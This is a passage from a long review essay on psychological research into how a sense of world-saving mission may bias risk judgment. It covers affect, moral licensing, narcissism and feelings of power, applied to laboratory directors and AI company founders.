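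The experiment doesn't show that feelings cause the effect. Efendic and colleagues point out that people may take "risky" to mean bad and "beneficial" to mean good, or the texts may change which examples come to mind. In another of Finucane's experiments, the link between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger under time pressure, as we would expect if people use a shortcut when they don't have time to think. A laboratory director has years to think, so she may rely on the shortcut less.

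The same process could mislead a project's opponents. Reading about high risks lowered perceived benefits by more than reading about high benefits lowered perceived risks. Someone who thinks constantly about a catastrophe may therefore underestimate how many people the technology would help.

### From "it is right" to "it will work"

Salvation framing presents a project as morally right as well as useful. The psychologists Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto studied whether moral approval affects people's factual beliefs.

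*What Dilemma?* (Liu and Ditto, 2013) reports that the more immoral people considered an act in itself, the less good and the more harm they expected from it. One of the paper's studies used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a large man in front of a runaway trolley would save several other people. Those who thought it wrong to push the man also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more pain, though neither belief follows from the moral view.

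Liu and Ditto surveyed 1,567 visitors to a psychology website about the death penalty, harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects, embryonic stem cell research and teaching teenagers about condoms. According to Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'*, participants rated how wrong each practice would be even if it achieved its aims. Those who considered condom education wrong even if it worked tended to think that condoms were less effective and that promoting them encouraged teenagers to have sex. People with strong moral convictions who considered themselves well informed were more likely to align their factual beliefs with their morals, which Liu and Ditto found especially disheartening.

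These correlations could also arise because people condemn practices they think do harm. Liu and Ditto therefore ran an experiment that changed people's moral views. *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity* (Liu, Wojcik and Ditto) describes it. Participants read an essay arguing that the death penalty was either right or wrong in itself. Neither essay mentioned the death penalty's consequences, such as deterring crime or executing innocent people.

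Readers of the essay supporting the death penalty came to see it as more moral and to expect more benefits and fewer drawbacks from it. Readers of the opposing essay shifted the other way and thought wrongful executions more likely. A purely moral argument had changed their estimate of a deadly risk. Salvation framing might have a similar effect, although participants may also have assumed that someone who argued so firmly had the facts on their side.

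### Thinking about one's values

Most people who join a laboratory with a mission already share its values. Barron, Becker and Huck (2025), in *Motivated political reasoning*, tested whether just thinking about such values affects beliefs. In their main comparison, about half of 760 Americans first gave their views on six moral questions, such as whether people should be free to migrate between countries. All the participants then judged how likely related factual claims were to be true, such as that all countries benefit economically from the free movement of labour.

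Thinking about values had no clear effect on the overall spread of beliefs, but it moved people on the left and right in opposite directions. The gap between them grew from 0.27 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale. Barron and colleagues had predicted a wider gap but had not specified this statistical test in advance. They suspect that people were conforming to their political side.

If the same shift happens in a laboratory where nearly everyone shares a mission, there may be no opposing group to balance it. Talking often about the mission could then move the whole staff towards the same convenient beliefs, while the laboratory's critics moved further the other way.

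Money had no such effect. Another 377 participants knew, while reporting their beliefs, that they would be dividing $3 between themselves and a related charity. Doubting the facts behind the cause would have given them an excuse to keep the money, but their beliefs were no different on average. Conviction may therefore distort beliefs more than greed does, though $3 is a much smaller incentive than a founder's shares in her company.

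### When people think they ought to be biased

In some situations, people think others should believe more than the evidence supports, although psychologists have usually assumed that people want to be objective and don't notice when they fail. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2020), in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, gave each of 839 people one of six stories in which the evidence favoured one belief and a moral concern favoured another. In one story, a woman learns that her husband has a cancer that only 15% of patients survive for more than a year, but her optimism would help him and the family.

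Participants estimated what a perfectly impartial AI with all of the character's information would believe, and then what the character ought to believe. Across the six stories, they put the accurate probability of the hopeful outcome at 31% on average, but thought the character should believe it was 41%. In the cancer story, the figures were 24% and 36%.

Fifty-three percent of participants recommended more optimism than they thought accurate. About 17% of all participants recommended a belief more hopeful than any they had called consistent with the evidence. A third did so in the story about a newly married man who statistically had a 70% chance of divorce.

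*People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reports later experiments in which people recognised when moral concerns had influenced their beliefs and still considered their reasoning ideal. They did not show the usual tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. Warning a founder that her mission makes her optimistic may therefore do little good, because she may feel obliged to be optimistic for the mission's sake.

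Moral concern can also make people demand more evidence. In every story in the 2020 experiment, the hopeful belief was the kind, loyal or respectful one. But believing that a dangerous project is safe would be morally risky, and in the 2023 experiments people approved of demanding more evidence for morally risky beliefs. A researcher who feels responsible for the people she might kill could be harder than a neutral scientist to convince that her project is safe.

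Timing may matter too. Cusimano and Lombrozo describe a study by Tenney, Logg and Moore in which people recommended extra optimism to someone who had made a decision and needed motivation to carry it out, but not to someone who was still deciding. A laboratory director has to motivate her staff while she is still deciding whether the project should continue.

### Good and bad news about AI

Recent experiments have varied how they describe AI to people, though more have tested warnings than promises. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effects on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about those effects, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI. That may not be a bias, since people who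 expect less environmental harm have less reason to want rules against it.

*What governs attitudes towards AI* reports that the perceived benefits of AI influenced people's attitudes towards using it, but not towards governing it.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain saw headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. In two of the experiments, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The article mainly analyzes the effects of the warnings, and it doesn't settle whether the headlines about benefits made AI seem safer.

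Larger harms don't necessarily worry people more. In three survey experiments with Chinese internet users, reported in *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance*, the prospect of losing personal property reduced acceptance of generative AI more than that of a loss to social welfare. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, similarly argue, partly from message tests with 1,063 people, that job losses and harm to mental health concern the public in a way that talk of extinction does not. They work for advocacy and campaign organisations and were looking for messages that would mobilise people, not measuring how likely people think a danger is.

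People can also take a danger more seriously without changing what they do. *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions* describes an experiment with 993 people, about half of whom received information suggesting that unrestricted AI tools weaken children's quantitative skills. On average, the information shifted beliefs by 0.43 standard deviations relative to the control group, from thinking the tools help to thinking they harm. Demand for the tools stayed the same, but support for collective restrictions rose. Someone who builds a technology while asking governments to restrain everyone may likewise sincerely believe it is dangerous.

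### Whether experts do the same

Most of these participants were members of the public, who may rely on general feelings because they know little about the technology. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,100 people in Germany with 119 academic AI experts, most of them also based there. Each person rated 15 of 71 possible developments, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat", for usefulness and personal risk.

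People who saw more benefit tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64 among the public and −0.30 among the experts. Differences in perceived benefit could therefore account for about 41% of the variation in perceived risk among the public and 9% among the experts.

Expertise seems to weaken the inverse relation without removing it. But the survey can't show that experience with AI caused the difference, and just over half of the experts described themselves as only well informed or as having basic knowledge. They were also academics, who may have less at stake than a company's founders.

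The experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did. When judging whether a development would be good or bad overall, they also gave benefits about three times as much weight as risks, while the public gave them about twice as much. This difference in weighting is closer to a difference in how much risk each group would accept for a given benefit than in how much risk it sees. The ratings don't show which group is right about the danger.

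*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that only 33% of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 10% of the public. A 2025 Pew survey had found favourable views among 56% of experts and 17% of the public.

Experts may also be harder to persuade. At a Harvard event in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 89 people estimated the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. The median rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Among people who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

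The event had no comparison group, and the attendees had chosen to come. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a few paragraphs of praise or warning would affect a founder as much as they affect a newcomer. But a founder's views may have been shaped a lot by how people described the technology to her years earlier.

### Expecting both salvation and catastrophe

Some people expect AI to bring both enormous benefits and dangers, including AI company staff who publicly give high odds of extinction. They don't fit the simple pattern in which one good or bad feeling determines how people judge both benefit and danger. Both expectations may come from a belief that AI will be extremely powerful. A system that can design a cure for most diseases might also be able to design a new disease, so news of a breakthrough could make these people both more hopeful and more afraid.

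Surveys that treat hope and fear as opposites can miss people who feel both. For this reason, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, measured perceived benefits and risks separately. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) notes that when surveys let people say they are equally excited and concerned about AI, a substantial share do, though some of them may feel only mildly about both.

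A person's hopes for a project may have lowered her estimate of its risk even if that estimate is still high. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might have said 15% if she had never joined the project. An experiment on food preservatives can't rule that out.

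## Experiments on moral licensing

A person who thinks of her work as saving lives might behave worse, even if her judgment of the risks stays the same, because she feels she has earned some leeway. Psychologists call this moral licensing: behaving less well after, or because of, doing or planning a good deed. For example, someone who volunteers all day may then feel free to drop litter on the way home.

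### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two main mechanisms for moral licensing. In one, a good deed earns a person moral credits that offset a later bad deed. She knows the second act is wrong but feels entitled to do it. In the other, a good record gives her moral credentials, which make a doubtful act look innocent to her.

*Moral credentials and the expression of prejudice* (Monin and Miller, 2001) introduced the idea of credentials. In one of its studies, participants chose a candidate for an imaginary job, and some had the opportunity to pick a woman or an African American. Participants then considered a second job, one stereotypically associated with men or with white people. Those who'd had that opportunity were more likely to reject a member of the same group for the second job. They had just shown that they weren't prejudiced, so preferring a white man may have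 seemed to them a practical decision.

The study didn't measure how participants saw their second choice. For this reason, Ethan Meyers, a reviewer whose comments appear in Chambers's *Revisiting moral licensing* (2023), doubted that the study tested credentials.

Suppose a laboratory director skips a safety test. If she is relying on moral credits, she knows it is a lapse and accepts a risk she would normally refuse, so her risk threshold has risen. If she is relying on moral credentials, she sees herself as a careful person making a sensible exception, which is closer to a misjudgment. Her estimate of the danger could stay the same in both cases.

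### How the effect shrank

*A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) combined 91 studies with 7,397 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.31. Published studies tended to show larger effects than unpublished ones, a sign of publication bias. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott, 2019) applied two statistical corrections to data from earlier reviews. One reduced the effect to −0.05 and the other to 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to small.

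Attempts to repeat well-known experiments were also unsuccessful. In 2009 Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin reported that people who wrote about their own good qualities then gave less to charity and cooperated less, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiments with 105, 150 and 940 people. Participants wrote a story about themselves using positive, negative or neutral words. Some then decided how much to pledge to charity. Others imagined managing a factory that had agreed to run its costly pollution filters 60% of the time, and chose how long to run them. The largest experiment used both tasks.

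None of the three experiments found a licensing effect. In each, roughly half the participants did not write about their own traits as instructed, which weakens the test. Excluding them didn't produce the effect either.

Participants in the factory task also estimated how much environmental damage a factory would do by running its filters less than agreed, and how likely it was to get caught. Writing about their virtues changed neither estimate. Almost no other licensing study measures how people judge risk. Most measure behavior such as hiring choices, donations, cheating and shopping, so even a strong licensing effect would be only indirect evidence about risk judgment.

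Monin and Miller's findings have also replicated poorly. A multi-site replication of one of their experiments found licensing, but the effect fell from d = 0.87 to d = 0.15. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the hiring study online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero when the second choice concerned ethnicity and reversed when that choice concerned gender, with d between −0.38 and −0.50 depending on which participants were included.

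Replicating only famous experiments may give an unrepresentative picture, so Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues, in *Moral Licensing*, randomly selected studies from about 110 that they could run online. They tested 25 findings, aiming for samples 2.5 times the original size. Licensing appeared in 73% of the original findings but only 8% of the replications (two findings, one only marginally significant). Another 20% of the replications showed the opposite, with people behaving better after a good deed, and 72% showed no clear effect.

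Another problem with the earlier reviews is that they included only studies whose authors had predicted licensing, as Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*. Their wider search covered 217 results from 31,242 people. They found reliable licensing only when the second act was bad, such as cheating (g = 0.25). An earlier good deed did not reliably make people less willing to do another. If this carries over to directors, a sense of virtue would be more likely to lead one to mislead a regulator than to spend less on safety research.

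### Whether anyone is watching

In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025) suggested that licensing is mainly about reputation, which would explain why so many replications fail. In their view, once a person has shown others that she is good, she can behave slightly less well and keep their good opinion. Someone alone at a computer has no audience, so the effect should disappear in online experiments.

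A meta-analysis of 115 experiments with 21,770 participants compared those in which other people could see what participants did with those in which they could not. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was medium when participants were explicitly observed (g = 0.51) and absent when they were not (g = −0.01). Donnelly and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues ran their studies online, so their results don't rule out licensing in front of an audience.

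The figure for observed participants comes from only 11 results covering 546 people, with a 95% interval of 0.00 to 0.79. When other people were in the room but could not directly see the participants' choices, the corrected effect was again about zero. Rotella and colleagues compared separate experiments and did not randomly assign people to an audience, so something else about those 11 results could explain the difference.

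One of the original studies fits the reputation theory poorly. Monin and Miller found that people who had established their credentials were more willing to voice a politically incorrect opinion even when the audience didn't know about those credentials and so couldn't take them into account. But this is a single result from a literature that has replicated badly, so it isn't a strong objection.

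Under the credentials mechanism, a good record should help most when an act is open to more than one interpretation, such as choosing a white candidate over an equally qualified Black one. But Rotella and colleagues found no clear difference in licensing between ambiguous acts and plainly bad ones.

### Good deeds still to come

Salvation framing usually concerns good that hasn't happened yet. Licensing would therefore matter more for a director who expects to cure a disease in ten years if people could feel licensed by good deeds they expect to do, as well as by those they have already done.

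*Prospective moral licensing* (Cascio and Plant, 2015) reports four studies in which people who expected to do something good, such as giving blood or helping with a fundraiser, showed more racial bias than others. In one of them, described in Pacific Standard's *Planning to Do Good Tomorrow Gives Us Permission to Be Bad Today*, 25 students who said they would give blood then expressed more prejudice on a questionnaire than two comparison groups of 29 and 27. Because some of the questions were openly racist, and moral credentials can't easily make an openly racist answer look innocent, Cascio and Plant concluded that moral credits explained the difference.

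The groups were small, and the students counted as planning a good deed were those who had agreed to it, so they may have differed from the others from the start. Rotella and colleagues found an average effect of g = 0.53 across five results of this kind, but they did not correct it for publication bias.

Cojoc and Stoian (2014), in *Dishonesty and charitable behavior*, studied a situation closer to that of someone who means to do good with the proceeds. Participants were paid according to a task score they reported themselves, so they could cheat undetected. Some knew in advance that they could give part of the money to charity. More of them cheated, and they then gave less than participants who had not known. Cojoc and Stoian suggest that cheating numbs the conscience. But the honest participants who knew about the charity also gave less, which numbing can't explain.

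In that experiment, people could cheat first and decide about the charity later, whereas in a project that is supposed to save lives, the risky act itself produces the benefit. Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) tested something similar to the second case in *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*. Each participant saw a number that a partner had supposedly rolled, rolled a die in private and reported the result. The pair could win money only if the numbers matched. An honest player should report about 3.3 matches in 20 rounds. Without a charity, the median was 3, and the researchers detected no cheating. When a win also sent a small donation to a charity the participant had chosen, the median rose to 4 with an honest partner and 5 with a partner who seemed to be cheating.

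People were apparently more willing to break a rule by lying about what they had rolled when the lie also benefited others, even though that benefit cost them nothing and they gained from the lie themselves. They knew what they had rolled, so they had not misjudged anything. The result supports Yudkowsky's worry that people find noble reasons for doing what benefits them, but it has little bearing on whether they underestimate danger.

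### Companies with good records

In *License to Ill*, Ormiston and Wong (2013) looked for licensing in real companies. They predicted that socially responsible conduct would earn a company's leaders moral credits, which the leaders would later spend by treating people less ethically. As Nealon reported for the University of California, they found that companies with a record of responsible behaviour were more likely to behave irresponsibly afterwards. The tendency was stronger when the chief executive tried to project a moral image.

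This evidence is the closest match to a founder who talks publicly about saving humanity, but companies were not randomly assigned to be responsible, so the link may have other causes. A company that expects a scandal may do good works first to limit the damage. Chief executives who cultivate a moral image may also be more likely to cut corners in the first place.

In *Social Performance Feedback and Managerial Moral Self-Regulation*, Perkins, Liu and colleagues combined company records with experiments on managers. Their evidence suggests that managers relax when their company exceeds its target for social performance and try harder when it falls short. Chance could explain part of this pattern in the records, because a more ordinary year is likely to follow an unusually good one. The experiments help address this problem because they linked managers' behaviour to how moral the managers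 felt.

*CSR, moral licensing and organizational misconduct*, a conceptual review, adds two cases. Volkswagen had won praise for its plans to make its cars greener before its misconduct came out, and Enron's chief executive Kenneth Lay had become a leading philanthropist before the company collapsed. Both cases fit licensing, but they are remembered because of the scandals, and a list like this leaves out companies that gave generously and then behaved well.

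Other researchers expect good deeds to have the opposite effect. *Bolstering Managers’ Resistance to Temptation* (2019) argues that a company's commitment to social responsibility can help its managers behave ethically.

### Careful people who stay careful

People also like to act consistently with how they see themselves. A director who has turned down a risky experiment may come to think of herself as careful, and turn down the next one for that reason.

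The best evidence for this kind of consistency comes from experiments in which researchers ask for a small favour and then a larger one. In one experiment that Ferguson and colleagues describe, people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. Across such studies, agreeing to the first request made people more willing to help again. The effect was 0.44, larger than the licensing effect Ferguson and colleagues found for bad acts. In a second analysis, of 132 results, people who had done something bad then tended to do more good (g = 0.27). A scientist who feels guilty about the danger she has created might therefore work harder on safety.

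Nobody can yet predict reliably when people will license themselves and when they will stay consistent. Donnelly and colleagues list individual studies suggesting that people license themselves when they think about their progress towards a moral goal, and stay consistent when they think about their commitment to it. Another study found licensing after good deeds that cost nothing and consistency after costly ones. If those results hold up, a laboratory that has only published a safety pledge would be more likely to lapse than one that has given up a profitable product. Whether they will is very uncertain, because other findings in this field have held up poorly.

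People can still do more good overall despite licensing. FernUni Schweiz, a Swiss university, describes laboratory experiments in which people who had donated once gave less the next time, yet repeated opportunities could still raise the total. The same may not hold for safety precautions, because ten careful decisions don't make up for an eleventh that releases a pathogen.

### A reputation for safety

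If Rotella and colleagues are right, a company known for its caution would be most prone to licensing when its admirers are watching. They expect people with good reputations to become only slightly less moral, because a serious offence would destroy the reputation. Such a company might publish a promised safety report late, but the theory doesn't predict that it would hide evidence of a catastrophe. The company would also have to prove itself again to an audience that didn't know its record, such as a new regulator.

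Observers may make moral licensing easier. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* describes research in which people condemned a hit-and-run driver less if they knew he had helped the homeless, and employees tolerated more abuse from a boss who had behaved morally before. Journalists and officials could similarly forgive a trusted laboratory for a lapse they would punish in a rival.

These findings are not a reason to watch such companies less. Rotella and colleagues note that people are generally more cooperative when they can earn a good reputation. Licensing is measured by comparing observed people who have just done something good with observed people who have not, so a company under scrutiny could allow itself a few lapses and still behave better than it would in private.

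## Studies of grandiosity, narcissism and power

People who set out to save the world may be more grandiose than others before they start. Grandiose people have an inflated sense of their own importance, ability or mission. Psychologists have examined whether such people judge risk worse, mostly by studying students, online volunteers and chief executives.

### A symptom, a trait and an accurate belief

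In psychiatry, grandiosity is a symptom of mania and one of the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder. During a manic episode, a person may believe she has a unique power to rescue humanity, and the belief may fade when the episode ends. "Messiah complex" is a popular expression, not a recognised diagnosis.

Most of the research concerns grandiose narcissism, a personality trait that everyone has to some degree. *Narcissism, Confidence, and Risk Attitude* (Campbell, Goodie and Foster, 2004) measured it with a standard 40-item questionnaire that includes the statement "If I ruled the world it would be a better place". The students tested scored about 17 out of 40 on average. Narcissistic personality disorder is much rarer than a high score. The trait differs from high self-esteem. *Narcissism and self-esteem* reports that people with either tend to be assertive, but narcissistic people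 are also more antagonistic.

A person may also be right that a great deal depends on her. If she runs one of the few laboratories that handle a deadly virus, she isn't grandiose to think her mistakes could kill thousands of people. Questionnaires record what people believe about themselves, so researchers can't easily use them to distinguish her from someone who only imagines such influence.

Watching someone's interviews doesn't settle the matter either. The American Psychiatric Association tells its members not to offer professional opinions about public figures they have not examined. *Grandiose narcissists and decision making* (O'Reilly and Hall, 2021) ends by applying its findings to Donald Trump, citing journalists' descriptions and other researchers' ratings of him. But its experiments were on paid online participants, so they provide no evidence about him or about the founder of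 an AI company.

### Betting on one's own knowledge

Campbell and colleagues asked students general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, and how sure they were of each answer. In the first study, 104 students were 80% confident on average and right 72% of the time. The more narcissistic students were more confident but no more accurate, so they were more overconfident (a correlation of 0.28).

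In two further studies, students could also bet on their answers. A correct answer won 100 points, and a wrong one lost

100 × c/(1 − c)

points, where c was the student's stated confidence. A student who was 80% sure stood to lose 400 points. That bet was fair if she really was right 80% of the time, but if she was right only 70% of the time, she lost an average of 50 points per bet.

A wrong answer given with 99% confidence lost 9,900 points. Two of these would lose more than the average student in the second study lost over all 101 questions (18,280 points). Someone can therefore be sensibly cautious on most questions and still lose heavily on the few where she feels sure.

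In both betting studies, the more narcissistic students lost more points. They were also more willing to bet in the smaller study (97 students, correlation 0.20), but not clearly so in the larger one (607 students, correlation 0.05). Narcissism's correlation with overconfidence was also weaker in the larger study, at 0.10 compared with 0.30. Across all three studies, that correlation averages about 0.15 when weighted by the number of students, so narcissism would account for only about 2% of the variation in overconfidence and would help very little in predicting a laboratory director's calibration.

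The larger study also tested whether bad results made students less confident. After seeing their scores, the more narcissistic students still expected to do better than others next time. Their forecasts depended heavily on what they had expected before they placed any bets.

These results suggest that narcissism affects confidence more reliably than it affects how much risk people will accept. However, O'Reilly and Hall cite studies in which narcissists understood the risks but thought the chance to shine outweighed them, which would mean they accepted more risk rather than misjudged it. They also cite a five-week study of stock investing in which narcissists chose more volatile shares and lost more.

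Amy Brunell and Melissa Buelow gave people gambling tasks and found a link between narcissism and risk-taking that was "very small and essentially meaningless", as Brunell put it in PsyPost's *Narcissists are not always risk takers despite what they say*. She suggested that narcissists exaggerate when researchers ask how many risks they take, which may explain some of the evidence for narcissistic risk-taking. Buelow and Brunell (2020) acknowledge in *Narcissism, the Experience of Pain, and Risky Decision Making* that findings on narcissism and decision-making vary.

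### Discounting expert advice

Even a badly overconfident director would do less harm if she listened to people who knew better. O'Reilly and Hall tested this with a business problem that most people get wrong. In the usual version, a company is worth between $0 and $100 a share to its owner, who alone knows the true value, and 50% more to the buyer. If the buyer offers $60, the owner will accept only if the company is worth $60 or less to him, which means $30 on average. It is then worth an average of $45 to the buyer, who has paid $60. Every positive offer loses money on average, so the buyer should offer nothing.

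The 252 participants could read three experts' opinions before deciding what to offer, and one expert, a finance professor, explained why the right offer was zero. Still, 225 participants got it wrong. The more narcissistic participants were more confident and rated expert advice as slightly less useful, but they opened as many of the expert opinions as others did. Narcissism had no clear link with getting the answer right. Any effect it had was indirect, through confidence, because more confident participants made worse decisions. After learning that they were wrong, the more narcissistic participants remained more confident than others and were more likely to blame distractions or the amount of reading.

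In a second experiment, participants guessed the dates of ten events in American history, saw the answers of a graduate student in history, and could then change their own. The student was always right, though participants didn't know that. Their average score rose from 0.5 correct answers to only 2.7, so most people passed up correct answers. The more narcissistic participants improved less, apparently because they were more confident from the start.

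Narcissists are also less likely to use reflective thinking when they solve problems, and their confidence in their intellect is often misplaced, according to the University of Waterloo's *Narcissists*.

Across four studies in *Pride before the fall* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2017), overconfidence predicted persisting with a failing choice only when the decision was public. In one study, 105 students considered whether to keep putting €1,000 into a company as its prospects worsened. By the third round, the expected return had fallen to €860. The students expected to have to justify their choices to a group, and those who were more confident about unrelated general knowledge were more willing to keep investing at a loss. In a second study, where students decided privately, the more confident ones were less likely to stick with a failing choice.

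A founder who has told the world that her project will save billions of people has publicly committed herself to it. If these results apply to her, being able to change her mind in private might make it easier to abandon the project. However, Ronay and colleagues studied overconfidence, not narcissism or a sense of mission, and their students had known their audience for only a few minutes.

### Believing that one will save the world

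A narcissist in the usual sense thinks she is cleverer and more powerful than other people. In *Communal Narcissism* (2012), Gebauer, Sedikides and colleagues proposed that some people satisfy the same desire for greatness by thinking they are exceptionally kind and helpful. They called the usual kind agentic narcissism and the second kind communal narcissism.

Their questionnaire comes closer than any other measure here to salvation framing. People rate 16 statements about themselves from 1 to 7, including "I will be able to solve world poverty" and "I am going to bring peace and justice to the world". But other items are about being an amazing listener or the best parent on the planet, so someone can score fairly high without any plans for humanity. A scientist with good reason to expect her vaccine to make her famous for helping people would also agree with some of the statements.

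Scores on this questionnaire were largely independent of scores on the standard one, so a test of ordinary narcissism could miss people with a grandiose view of their own goodness. Communal narcissists also tended to exaggerate their knowledge of subjects like humanitarian aid organisations. They saw themselves as warm and helpful, but the people who rated them in a group study did not. Overestimating the good one will do could lead a person to accept greater risks, just as overestimating any other benefit of a project could.

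In 2019, a team led by Angela Nehrlich that included Gebauer reported that communal narcissism was related to how helpful people thought they were, but not to how much they helped when researchers measured it. However, PsyPost's *Narcissism's role in pandemic behavior might be more complex than previously thought* reported that people with some narcissistic traits were more likely to help others during the Covid-19 pandemic, probably because helping made them feel important or competent. A desire for praise can lead people to help, at least when others can see them do it.

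*Re-assessing communal narcissism* (Żemojtel-Piotrowska, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) divides the trait into sanctity and heroism. *I am so wise* defines sanctity as an inflated view of one's own kindness and morality, and heroism as an inflated sense of importance that comes from exceptional efforts to improve society. A founder who believes she will rescue humanity sounds more like a case of heroism.

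The two forms, sanctity and heroism, may be linked to opposite attitudes to war. *Support for war is associated with narcissistic personality traits* (Dolan, 2025) describes a survey of 789 Polish adults in which people high in sanctity were more in favour of peace, while people high in heroism were more accepting of war. Those high in heroism were also more involved in activities for both peace and war, apparently because they felt responsible for protecting their community by any means necessary. The survey took place while the war in neighbouring Ukraine was intensifying, so accepting war may have meant accepting self-defence. It did not measure how dangerous respondents thought a war would be.

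Communal narcissists may also be more willing to act without permission. *Communal Narcissism and Sadism as Predictors of Everyday Vigilantism* found that they were more likely to report punishing wrongdoers on their own authority. This is relevant to whether such people would accept outside checks, but confronting someone who jumps a queue is very different from releasing a dangerous technology. Nobody seems to have tested whether communal narcissists underestimate the risk of a disaster.

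### Chief executives and their photographs

Few chief executives will fill in a narcissism questionnaire, so in 2007 Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick looked for signs of narcissism in public records on 111 chief executives of American computer companies between 1992 and 2004. The signs included how prominent the chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, how often company press releases named him, how often he said "I" rather than "we" in interviews, and how much more he earned than the next-highest-paid executive.

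The chief executives who scored higher changed their companies' strategies more and made more and larger acquisitions. Their companies had bigger wins and bigger losses, but on average performed about as well as the others.

Each of these proxies is weak alone. A publicity department may choose the photograph, and a board sets the chief executive's pay, which may be high because he is unusually good at his job. Combining the proxies helps only if they don't all reflect something else, such as how much the company depends on one person. The records also can't show whether the chief executives misjudged the risks of their acquisitions or judged them correctly and took them anyway. A struggling company's board might also hire a flamboyant outsider because it has already decided to gamble.

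The average result is less reassuring for dangerous technology than for computer companies. An investor who owns shares in many companies can offset one chief executive's large losses with another's large gains. No gain can offset a disaster that kills everyone, so the size of the swings then matters more than the average, as in Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet.

Later studies of chief executives, which O'Reilly and Hall review, link narcissism to more investment in new technology, but also to fraud, overpaying for acquisitions and manipulating reported earnings. In one study, narcissistic chief executives resisted the influence of their fellow directors' experience, and even adopted strategies opposite to those it would suggest. But O'Reilly and Hall note that fast, confident decisions may help in a crisis when nobody has definite information, and Campbell and colleagues expect narcissists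 to do well where overconfidence does no harm, as in a rising stock market.

### Feeling powerful

Personality is hard to change in a laboratory, but researchers can briefly make people feel powerful, often by asking them to recall a time when they had power over someone else. Because researchers can assign people to the powerful group at random, the group doesn't consist of people who sought power.

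In five studies published in 2006, Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky found that people who felt powerful were more optimistic about risks and readier to take them. In a version of the disease problem, subtly reminding people of power made them gamble more, whether the wording emphasised gains or losses. Differences in optimism about the danger statistically accounted for the extra risk-taking. If that is right, feeling powerful distorts people's estimates of risk and does not only make them willing to accept more of it.

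In 2009, Nathanael Fast and colleagues reported that power creates illusory control, a belief that one can influence things one can't. When a prize depended on predicting the roll of a die, people who had recalled having power were more likely to want to roll it themselves, though this couldn't improve their chances.

Related experiments have replicated badly. Galinsky had found that recalling power makes people worse at seeing things from another person's point of view. The multi-site project that retested Monin and Miller's licensing experiment also retested this finding and found almost no effect. In 2015, Eva Ranehill and colleagues repeated a famous experiment on "power posing" with 200 people. Those who held an expansive pose felt more powerful but took no more risks. Neither project repeated the dice task or Anderson and Galinsky's measures of optimism, so those results could still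 hold, but the effects are probably smaller than reported.

Recalling power for a few minutes is also very different from holding it for years. A laboratory director controls her staff, her budget and the launch date, so her sense of control is partly accurate. It becomes an illusion if she believes she also controls such things as whether a thief will steal the pathogen or whether a hidden flaw will become apparent in time. Years in the job might teach her the limits of her control or, if they go well, persuade her that it has none.

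### Whether the mission attracts grandiose people or creates them

Suppose a survey found that founders of world-saving projects were unusually grandiose. Grandiose people might have sought out the work, the work might have made them grandiose, or investors might have preferred to fund grandiose founders.

Some evidence fits the first explanation. *Narcissism and Entrepreneurship*, a review of research on founders, concludes that narcissists overestimate their skills, underestimate the difficulties of a venture and expect better returns, so they are drawn to high-risk, high-reward projects. Good causes may also attract them. *Further Evidence for the Dark-Ego-Vehicle Principle* sets out the idea that some narcissistic people use activism to gain status and display their moral superiority. According to its title, people with higher pathological grandiosity were more involved in activism for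 sexual and gender minorities. This correlation doesn't show that most activists are grandiose or that their cause is wrong.

Selection could make grandiosity much more common among founders of world-saving projects without changing anyone's personality. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people in every 1,000 are highly grandiose, and that 5% of them start such a project, compared with 1% of everyone else. That gives 5 highly grandiose founders and 9 others, so more than a third of founders are highly grandiose, compared with a tenth of the population. The unilateralist's curse would make founders look too optimistic even if personality played no part.

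The power experiments are the best evidence for the second explanation because they randomly assigned people to feel powerful, but their replication record is doubtful. They also changed how powerful people felt for only a few minutes, which is not the same as making someone grandiose. For the third explanation, Ronay and colleagues cite research showing that overconfident people tend to emerge as leaders in small groups and to be chosen when organisations select leaders. Investors may respond to confidence in the same way.

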